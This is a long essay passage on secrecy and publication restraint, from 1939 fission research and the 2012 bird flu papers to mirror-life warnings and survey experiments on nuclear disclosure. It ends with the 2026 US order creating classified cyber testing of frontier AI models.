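U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, sued under FOIA and obtained two intelligence memos in June 2026, then less censored copies in November. Hart quotes them in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter that favours the laboratory explanation. In January 2025 the CIA joined the FBI and the Energy Department in judging a research-related incident the more likely origin of Covid-19. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured natural contact with an animal. Until November the government had blacked out the sentence saying that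 the CIA had "low confidence" in its judgment. The agency had already said this publicly in January 2025, so the deletion protected no secret and made the judgment look firmer than it was.

Officials can also choose what to release. On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, published documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, of lying to Congress. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, notes that nobody had independently verified the documents and that Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. Sagar worries that leakers select what suits them, and this worry applies equally to officials who can declassify documents.

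The dispute was still active in late November. Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that the intelligence director's office maintained it could not release more, while a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence said the reports remained readable after redaction. Kamb writes for U.S. Right to Know, which has an interest in the outcome.

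Further releases could show how well the agencies reasoned, but they may not reveal where the virus came from. In an October 2023 memo quoted by Hart, the National Intelligence Council said it had "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list. It also said that evidence of a Chinese laboratory holding the virus, or a close relative, would significantly support a laboratory origin. If such evidence exists, it is probably in Chinese files, which American courts cannot order released.

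## Scientists who withheld their own results

Scientists practise publication restraint when they delay, shorten or withhold a paper because they think it dangerous. A biologist who finds a dangerous result usually has to decide, alone or with a few colleagues, whether to publish it, because no official has classified it. Physicists faced the same choice in 1939, before any government had a bomb project. Some scientists have also postponed the experiments themselves, so there were no results to leak. Scientists can do either without a law or clearance, but they cannot make a colleague who disagrees do the same.

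### Fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, who organized the 1945 petition to Truman, first proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with one another. Nobody yet knew how to start a nuclear chain reaction. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

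News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. If each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the possibility of bombs and promised to cable if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy.

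By mid-March the Paris and Columbia groups had both found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists submitted their papers the day after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi still thought secrecy was wrong, but said he would accept the majority's wish, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would go on submitting papers, so that the date of receipt would prove who was first, but journals would not print them yet. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Joliot replied, "my opinion is to publish now".

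He and his colleagues had sensible reasons, given what they knew. They expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they could tell, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and then their research funding. They also thought that manuscripts passed around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the discovery before them, so the secret seemed to be out. In their next paper, in April, they estimated three or four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After it appeared, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

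Szilard's effort to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940, after the war had changed people's minds. The American government still left secrecy to the physicists, and an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. At Columbia, the physicist George Pegram asked Fermi to keep back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to slow them in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Other scientists protested, and within weeks Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which let harmless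 ones through and held the rest.

The carbon measurement is the best argument for what they did. Any well-equipped laboratory could have repeated it, but German physicists got it wrong when they tried, and gave up on carbon in favour of deuterium, of which they never had enough. A published American figure would have shown them their mistake. Secrecy can therefore delay even a rival capable of discovering the fact, by leaving an error uncorrected. Weart suggests only that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. This caution is right, because the German project had other weaknesses.

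The lack of publications also hinted at secret research. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits by itself. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the former Pentagon research director Herbert York believed that the lack of any American response helped convince Soviet scientists that a secret project existed. In 1942 Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. This probably did little harm, since Soviet intelligence already knew of the Western research.

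Official classification soon replaced the physicists' own arrangement and kept the papers secret until after the war. In April 1946 the *Physical Review* received a letter from the physicist Richard Tolman about releasing withheld research, with a statement that the army wanted to loosen its wartime restrictions (excerpted in APS News, 2024). Turner's paper appeared that year, six years late.

Ordinary Americans had no part in the decision of 1940, but they had been free to discuss atomic bombs in 1939. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery of fission, finds that the prospect of such a bomb was common knowledge at the time, but that discussion of what it would mean for morality or international relations was neither widespread nor deep.

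### Why one dissenter is enough

Joliot's refusal is an example of a general problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result. Each wants to do what is best for everyone, but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that this means publishing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is:

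0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

With 50 laboratories, the chance that all of them stay silent falls to about 8 per cent. For ten laboratories to all stay silent nine times out of ten, each could misjudge the matter only about 1 per cent of the time.

In the fuller model, each scientist's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error. If the harm from publishing equals the typical size of the errors (one standard deviation), a single scientist will wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four will do so about half the time. This can happen even when no one is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic scientist decides whether the result is published, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

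Real scientists differ from those in the model in ways that make silence both harder and easier to maintain. Joliot's group in Paris cared about credit and funding, which made publication more likely than honest error alone would. Columbia's physicists released their papers largely because the Paris group had already published, so one defection can cause others. But scientists who talk to one another tend to reach similar judgments. If all ten laboratories always judged alike, silence would hold 95 per cent of the time instead of 60. Szilard's constant letters and visits were therefore sensible, even though he could not compel anyone.

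Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Scientists can share their evidence before deciding. A scientist who favours publication while everyone else stays silent can take the disagreement as a sign that their own judgment is wrong. The group can also vote, with the losers complying even if they remain unconvinced. Fermi lost such a vote in March 1939 and complied, though he was unconvinced, but Joliot had not taken part and was not bound by the result.

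The problem is reversed when any one party can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council. American declassification often works this way, because each agency whose information appears in a document has to review it. If ten agencies had to agree, and each wrongly objected 5 per cent of the time, a harmless document would be released only 60 per cent of the time. Agencies therefore tend to release too little, whereas scientists who rely on their own restraint tend, as a group, to release too much.

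One objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour such people, but they answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much, which would have made some defiance useful. The forum reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their admission. But the record of political leaks is a poor guide to weapon recipes, because a recipe can't be taken back once a hostile government has it.

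### Genes, codes and the directive of 1985

American microbiologists avoided the problem in 1974. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and worried that they might accidentally create dangerous microbes. A group of them publicly called for a voluntary halt to some kinds of experiment until scientists could discuss the risks. The halt lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

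The Asilomar scientists had some advantages over Szilard. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the halt lasted only about seven months, and anyone who waited could expect to start again soon. They also had no finished results to hide, so Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists can keep a discovery secret for years. Its organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so they dealt with accidents and not with a government that might want to use what they published.

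The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been almost alone in the United States in studying cryptography, the design and breaking of codes. In the late 1970s university researchers began publishing strong codes, and an NSA employee warned an engineering society that this might break the law on arms exports. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the agency before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. The government had earlier imposed a secrecy order on his encryption device under the Invention Secrecy Act, then withdrawn it after protests.

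The scheme depended on goodwill and could not cover foreign researchers. Xerox decided not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle because the NSA objected, but in 1989 John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it on the internet. Classification had not protected this kind of knowledge for long either. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. They kept it secret until 1997, but American academics published the idea in 1976. Banks and shops now rely on it to protect online payments, so successful restraint would have deprived the public of a large benefit.

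The argument about codes was part of a broader one about restricting scientific communication. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American research, and such restrictions had been debated since a Pentagon advisory report of 1976, according to the Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. The White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered a review to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" science. This category would let officials restrict research without meeting the tests for classification. According to LSU Health Sciences Center, the presidents of several research universities argued that the government should classify whatever it really needed to protect.

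President Reagan largely accepted their view in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers "fundamental research", meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development (*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985)). The White House announced that the products of such research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (statement held by the Reagan Library, 1985). If national security requires control, the government is to control the research by classifying it (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)*).

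The directive applies only to federally funded research and leaves existing statutes, such as those on exports, in force, so it is slightly too strong to call classification the only federal control on basic research since then, as people often do. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards of a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. Still, the directive gave officials a fairly simple choice between classifying a university result and letting its authors decide whether to publish. Journals took on some of the responsibility in the early 2000s. Bostrom and colleagues recount that a group of journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse after publishing two studies that some people thought might help weapon makers.

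### Bird flu, 2011–12

This arrangement faced its hardest test in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

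In December an advisory board of outside experts recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods or the mutations. The journals were willing to wait if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them. In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists announced a 60-day pause in such experiments; it lasted about a year. But officials had no ready system for sharing an unclassified paper with selected foreigners, and a World Health Organization meeting attended mostly by influenza specialists favoured full publication. In March the board reversed its recommendation after reviewing revised versions, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers were out by the end of June.

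The restraint had started too late to be secure, although nobody leaked the papers. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, and reviewers had copies. The board had in effect recommended Szilard's 1939 scheme, in which trusted laboratories would read results withheld from the public. In 1940 Breit had needed only a few weeks and some letters to editors to organize restraint, because nearly all the authors he worried about were in one country and most shared an enemy. But in 2012 the scientists who needed to know the mutations, for instance to watch for them in poultry, worked all over the world.

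### The American rules since 2025

American policy has since moved towards stopping dangerous experiments before they produce results to publish. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to restrict research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and that July the NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, as Reason (2025) reported. A government-wide policy followed in July 2026, replacing frameworks from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

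The United States Government's new policy (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks or is likely to achieve any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist vaccines, if the work could seriously harm society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) notes that this rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. An independent body reviews borderline proposals, within 90 days if practicable. A scientist who fails to recognize and report prohibited research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

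The government is less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review and expects authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. But funding for borderline work can come with conditions on how researchers share information, and universities must avoid releasing anything that compromises national security. These requirements can apply to research that nobody has classified, so they are hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive.

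The policy also has little power over privately funded research. A laboratory with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

### Mirror life

The new policy also bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, a danger that biologists themselves had publicized. Many biological molecules have a "handedness", like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions of those in ordinary life. In December 2024, 38 scientists (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape viruses, predators and immune systems, which recognize molecules partly by their shape. It could use fewer nutrients at first, but if it overcame that handicap, it could infect people, animals and plants, and most existing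 antibiotics would probably have little effect. The warning is partly extrapolation, because nobody can fully test it without building the organism.

Several of the 38 scientists had previously regarded making a mirror organism as a long-term goal. The 38 published a 299-page technical report with their warning instead of withholding it, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times by academics in Singapore. Publishing was a reasonable risk because they estimated that the technology was at least a decade away and would need large investment, so the report gave a would-be attacker little immediate help. The scientists and funders who might one day have built the bacterium also had to know about the danger before they could agree to avoid it.

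Their appeal has won wide support. In March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has joined the call for a worldwide moratorium. The synthetic biologist John Glass says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) that nearly everyone agrees with that description. But no binding international ban exists, and scientists disagree about how early in the research to stop. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the methods used to produce them could also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible want a ban, while others want heavy restrictions on the research.

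At present only a few well-funded laboratories could make serious progress, so few groups could break the agreement. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living parts and with ordinary handedness, that could grow and divide for a few generations. If such work becomes cheap, the agreement will be harder to maintain because many more groups will be able to ignore it.

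### Biological data and AI models

Some scientists have begun trying to keep dangerous biological knowledge from AI models as well as from readers, by leaving it out of the data the models learn from. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from a language model's training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material, but could still use such information if a user supplied it in a question.

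The omitted genomes remain in public databases, so anyone with the published model and enough skill can try to train it on them. Leaving data out makes misuse slower and more expensive, much as classification does for bomb designs. Withholding could achieve more with data that nobody has published yet, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus to spread. Some biosecurity researchers want to keep the most dangerous new data in controlled databases. Somebody would then have to decide who gets access, which was also the problem in 2012.

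The American policy of July 2026 mostly does not restrict the computational design of biological agents. Researchers may design novel agents on computers unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern, but the restrictions apply once they propose to make a dangerous one. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects.

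### Restraint compared with classification

| | Scientists' restraint | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days, if the people involved agree | Immediate for nuclear weapon data; otherwise an official must notice the result |
| Reach | Willing scientists in any country | Everyone under one government's law, willing or not |
| Reversibility | Authors can publish whenever they choose | Agencies must approve release, often decades later |
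| Expertise | Strong on the science, weaker on what rivals are doing | Strong on rivals, weaker on new science |
| Accountability | Usually no appeal and no duty to explain | Formal appeals and FOIA requests, though slow ones |

Speed is the clearest advantage of restraint. Szilard was asking for secrecy more than a year before any American official would consider it, and the carbon measurement would probably have appeared in print if he had waited for the government. Scientists' expertise is less reliable than it looks, because people who know how something works may not foresee how others will use it. Fermi and Joliot understood fission as well as anyone, but both thought bombs were far off, and the Berkeley physicists published a clue to plutonium without noticing it.

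Scientists can also end their own silence more easily than an outsider can open a government file, which matters most if the fear proves exaggerated. The pause on recombinant DNA ended within months, whereas an official who had classified the technique would have had little reason to release it. But voluntary restraint weakens over time as more people learn the secret or acquire the skill. It works best for holding a result for weeks or months while people decide what to do, and is too fragile to protect a weapon design that should stay secret for decades.

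### Who gets a vote

Scientists who govern themselves can exclude the public just as officials do. After Asilomar, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Most participants in the 2012 meeting that favoured publishing the bird flu papers worked in the same field and had a professional interest in continuing the research, although a pandemic would have affected everyone else too.

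Bostrom and colleagues see a similar difficulty in their own proposal for a vote. If only people able to carry out a project can vote on it, the result will favour the project, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. They mention that everyone the decision affects could vote instead, but don't settle which group should.

One reply is that people can judge a kind of research without seeing the dangerous details, as Dennis Thompson suggested for secret policies. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA. The city council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents, who questioned scientists on both sides and then recommended allowing the work with extra precautions. People likewise would not need to read a list of mutations to decide whether they want anyone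 to make bird flu more contagious.

That reply depends on scientists announcing that they are withholding something. The microbiologists of 1974 and the influenza researchers of 2012 did so, and their critics could respond. The physicists of 1940 could not have announced their silence without alerting Germany, so nobody outside their circle could object. Official rules still give the public a small role. In its 2026 policy, the United States Government encourages universities to put local residents on the committees that first review risky biological research, but doesn't require them to. The national review body must report to the public each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security.

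## Surveys and experiments: does disclosure change what people think?

The case against secrecy assumes that citizens who learned more about nuclear war would deliberate about it differently. Disclosure could change what people know, which policies they favour, or what they do, but a change in one need not lead to a change in the next. People may learn that a war would kill hundreds of millions and still think nuclear weapons are necessary, or they may come to oppose the weapons without acting on that view.

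The research on these questions is uneven. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, mapped 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Only about a fifth used samples representative of the general population. Researchers preregistered just four studies, publishing their plans in advance to make it harder to pick out favourable results later. Ten articles measured action with a validated scale (a set of questions that earlier research had checked), and two measured knowledge that way. Recent work mostly measures opinion, by asking whether people approve of using the weapons or support a policy.

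### Expecting a war and naming other problems

In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues examined why Americans who expected a nuclear war rarely named it among the country's most important problems. Respondents saw it as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems "here and now". They also thought they could do nothing about it. Neither reason is a lack of facts, and the 2026 article on technological lock-in uses the finding to explain neglect without appealing to secrecy.

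Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, several unpublished, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. About 77 per cent supported a freeze on both sides' nuclear arms. But most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing to prevent it.

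Americans had therefore come to expect the worst for themselves without reading a war plan. If they had seen the secret death tolls of 1961, they would have learned less about their own danger than about what their government was prepared to do to people in China, Poland or Finland.

Recent polls have found similar results. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely* reports that 46 per cent of Americans expect their country to get into a nuclear war within ten years, while 37 per cent think it unlikely. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* reports that 32 per cent thought a nuclear war likely within three years, based on a poll of 1,000 adults in October 2024. Yet in mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans most often named inflation as the country's most serious problem.

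Many people also don't know what is already public. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 30 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with their country's nuclear weapons policy, and 43 per cent with the weapons' effects. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Most Americans don't know much about nuclear weapons* (2023), 60 per cent wanted to learn more, most often about how the weapons work and what they do. Anyone can look up the basics of both, so declassification alone would not meet this demand.

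### A film that 100 million people watched

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. It drew about 100 million viewers, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Researchers rushed to measure its effects. In one study, Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989).

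Fiske summarizes the results of dozens of such studies. People became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own survival. They thought about nuclear war more often, but only for several weeks. Their views on arms control and defence spending did not measurably change, and neither did their belief that they could influence either. Some rang an antinuclear telephone line or contacted campaign groups, mostly to ask for information, but Congress and the White House did not receive large numbers of letters.

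Most of these studies may understate the film's effect on opinion. The press covered the film so heavily that people who had not watched it also thought more about nuclear war afterwards, and comparing viewers with non-viewers misses any effect on both groups. Support for a freeze was already high and had little room to grow. The film also proposed no policy. One study of students found that viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, but most others found no such change. Scientists also announced the nuclear winter findings in those months, but Powell observes in a master's thesis that nuclear war seemed no more imminent to the public than before.

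These results count against the idea that the public neglects nuclear war mainly because it is hard to picture. The film made nuclear war easy to picture for nearly half the country, but policy preferences did not change.

### One minute on nuclear winter

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports a more direct test of information. Ingram recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons from an online panel. Half of each group first answered questions about nuclear winter, then looked for one minute at two graphics showing how many people might starve after a nuclear war. Beforehand, only 7.5 per cent of the Americans and 3.2 per cent of the Britons said they had a good understanding of the subject from recent media or culture, although nobody had kept the research secret.

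Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over largely rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Ingram asked how strongly they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia. The percentages below are calculated from his counts.

| Country | Supported a nuclear strike, not told about nuclear winter | Supported it, told | Difference |
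|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points |
| Both | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | 3.3 points |

Ingram describes his findings as statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The combined sample meets that level on a standard test of two proportions, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. Neither country meets it separately, as the figure is about one in 13 for the United States and one in seven for Britain.

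In his summary, he emphasizes a larger fall, of about a third, among American Democrats and British Conservatives, whose parties were then in power. The number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30, from 96 to 66, while the American total fell by only 27, so support among other Americans did not fall. Information may have affected the president's own voters most, but a researcher who compares enough subgroups will usually find a large difference in one of them by chance.

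The experiment also can't separate the effect of the graphics from that of the earlier questions, in which people had to estimate how many would starve. Ingram asked what had influenced people's answers, with global famine among the options, but does not report the replies. ScienceAlert notes that the report had not been peer-reviewed. The graphics relied on the 2022 famine estimates, which depend on the disputed soot figures, though Ingram told respondents that scientists disagreed. A fair reading is that a minute of alarming information changed the answer of about one person in 30 to a hypothetical question asked minutes later.

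### When the question states the deaths

In a 2017 study, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if they knew how many people it would kill. Respondents read about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city could save some 20,000 American soldiers from dying in a ground invasion. A majority approved of the strike even when told it would kill two million Iranian civilians, the kind of figure that officials withheld in 1961.

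*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports similar experiments with the same scenario. A substantial share of respondents again supported the nuclear strike, although they knew the United States would win the war either way. Respondents preferred a ground war fairly strongly if it would cause up to 1,000 American casualties, but this preference weakened as the projected toll rose. Kennedy's officials had also given most weight to American losses when they judged the SIOP, and this evidence suggests that a better-informed public might have done the same.

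The scenario limits how far this result generalizes. Respondents had to weigh harm to foreign civilians directly against harm to American soldiers, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons, so they were not deciding about a war that could endanger everyone. As Kause and colleagues point out, a short story on a screen also captures only part of what a leader would face in a crisis.

Other experiments found that information reduced support. In 2018 researchers gave a representative sample of Americans details of the human and material harm from conventional and nuclear attacks. Those who learned about the specific harm became less willing to support nuclear use, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*. Describing what happens to people may affect readers more than giving a casualty total, or the results may differ because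 this experiment did not include 20,000 threatened soldiers.

Opinion can also change over decades, which no experiment can reproduce. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), American approval of the 1945 atomic bombings fell from 85 per cent that year to 57 per cent in 2005 and 46 per cent in 2015, though the wording of the poll questions varied somewhat. The article argues that most Americans still support the attacks but wish the government had explored alternatives. Franck's and Szilard's groups had proposed alternatives in the papers that officials censored or locked away. The release of those papers may have contributed to the fall in approval, but so may the death of the generation that fought the war.

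### The authority of a secret

Secrecy can also affect how people judge information once they have it. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, people rated government documents as higher in quality when the researchers described them as secret.

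*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, in The New York Times, describes the method. The researchers used two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had already released both papers under FOIA, and the researchers varied only the label. People also judged a decision to be wiser and better reasoned when they believed it was based on secret information.

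People have some reason to trust secret information more, because it is sometimes better. An intercepted message may reveal what a foreign government would never say publicly. But a secret label is a poor guide to the quality of a bomb damage study, which depends on its physics. In 1961 the joint staff claimed in a secret document that firestorms "may or may not occur", and its readers could not easily compare that claim with outside criticism. If those readers shared the bias toward secret information, the classification stamp made a weak argument more persuasive. Officials who handle secret papers every day may be less impressed by the stamp than other people, or they may value it more because access sets them apart. Officials could test this by having analysts rate the same reports with and without the markings.

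The finding suggests that secrecy could weaken outside critics in public debate even when it hides nothing they need. A scientist who estimates deaths from published data must compete with officials who can say they have seen more. Officials can also gain support by revealing a little, a practice that *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) calls quasi-secrecy. The article draws on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples and argues that comments from anonymous officials can raise support for military force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

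### Would apathy survive full disclosure?

The studies measured mostly opinions, and the evidence about action comes almost entirely from one film.

| Study | Knowledge and expectations | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* studies, in Fiske | Bleaker expectations; more thought for several weeks | No measurable change on policy in most studies | Requests for information, little protest |
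| Ingram, 2023 | Not tested after the graphics | Support for a nuclear strike 3.3 points lower | Not measured |
| Sagan and Valentino, 2017 | Deaths stated in the scenario | Majority approved of the strike | Not measured |
| Harm experiment, 2018 | Harm described to respondents | Less support for nuclear use | Not measured |
| Travers and colleagues, 2014 | Same information rated higher when secret | Decisions rated wiser when based on secrets | Not measured |

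A sceptic can conclude that disclosure would have changed little. Americans in the 1980s expected to die in a nuclear war and favoured a freeze, but did nothing. Fiske points out that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, even on matters where nothing is secret. She also argues that inaction is reasonable for people who correctly believe their efforts would make no difference.

That last point can also support the opposite conclusion, because secret decisions give people good reason to feel powerless. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb programme before most of the public argument about it took place, so a citizen who thought protest useless would have been right. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views than other Americans. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. If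 so, learning that a decision is pending might move people to act more than learning a death toll would. The fallout campaigners had a specific demand, a test ban, and could see whether governments met it.

Secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole feeling, however. Activists also tended to believe that they controlled their own lives, which has little to do with government secrecy. None of the experiments in the table told people about a real decision that was still open and then checked whether they felt more able to influence it. University of Maryland (2019) came closer to real deliberation by explaining nuclear weapons and current debates to respondents before asking their opinions. But every respondent received this background, so the survey could not measure its effect.

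Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes several cycles of activism and apparent passivity in Americans' response to nuclear weapons, with a long quiet period from 1963 to the late 1970s. These cycles do not fit permanent apathy, and secrecy cannot explain them either, because the war plans were secret both during the fallout protests of the late 1950s and when the protests faded. Secrecy may still have kept public engagement lower throughout.

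## Secrecy in the government review of frontier AI models

Since June 2026, it has been possible in the United States to follow a secret decision while officials are still making it, which was not possible in any of those experiments. The government reviews some frontier AI models (the most capable systems of their time) before release, under rules it will not publish. Historians waited decades for the files on the hydrogen bomb, but journalists, legislators and a nonprofit group are contesting this secrecy while officials apply the rules.

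### The order of 2 June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, did most of the government's public testing of AI models and published some of its assessments. In early May the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month it removed the agreements' details from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

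Officials had become worried about models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the administration's thinking. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to do two things.

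They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials, who share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

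The choice of the NSA matters because the agency both protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws helps with both jobs, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the agency reports the flaws it finds or keeps some for its own use. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, through which agencies and companies find flaws and distribute patches.

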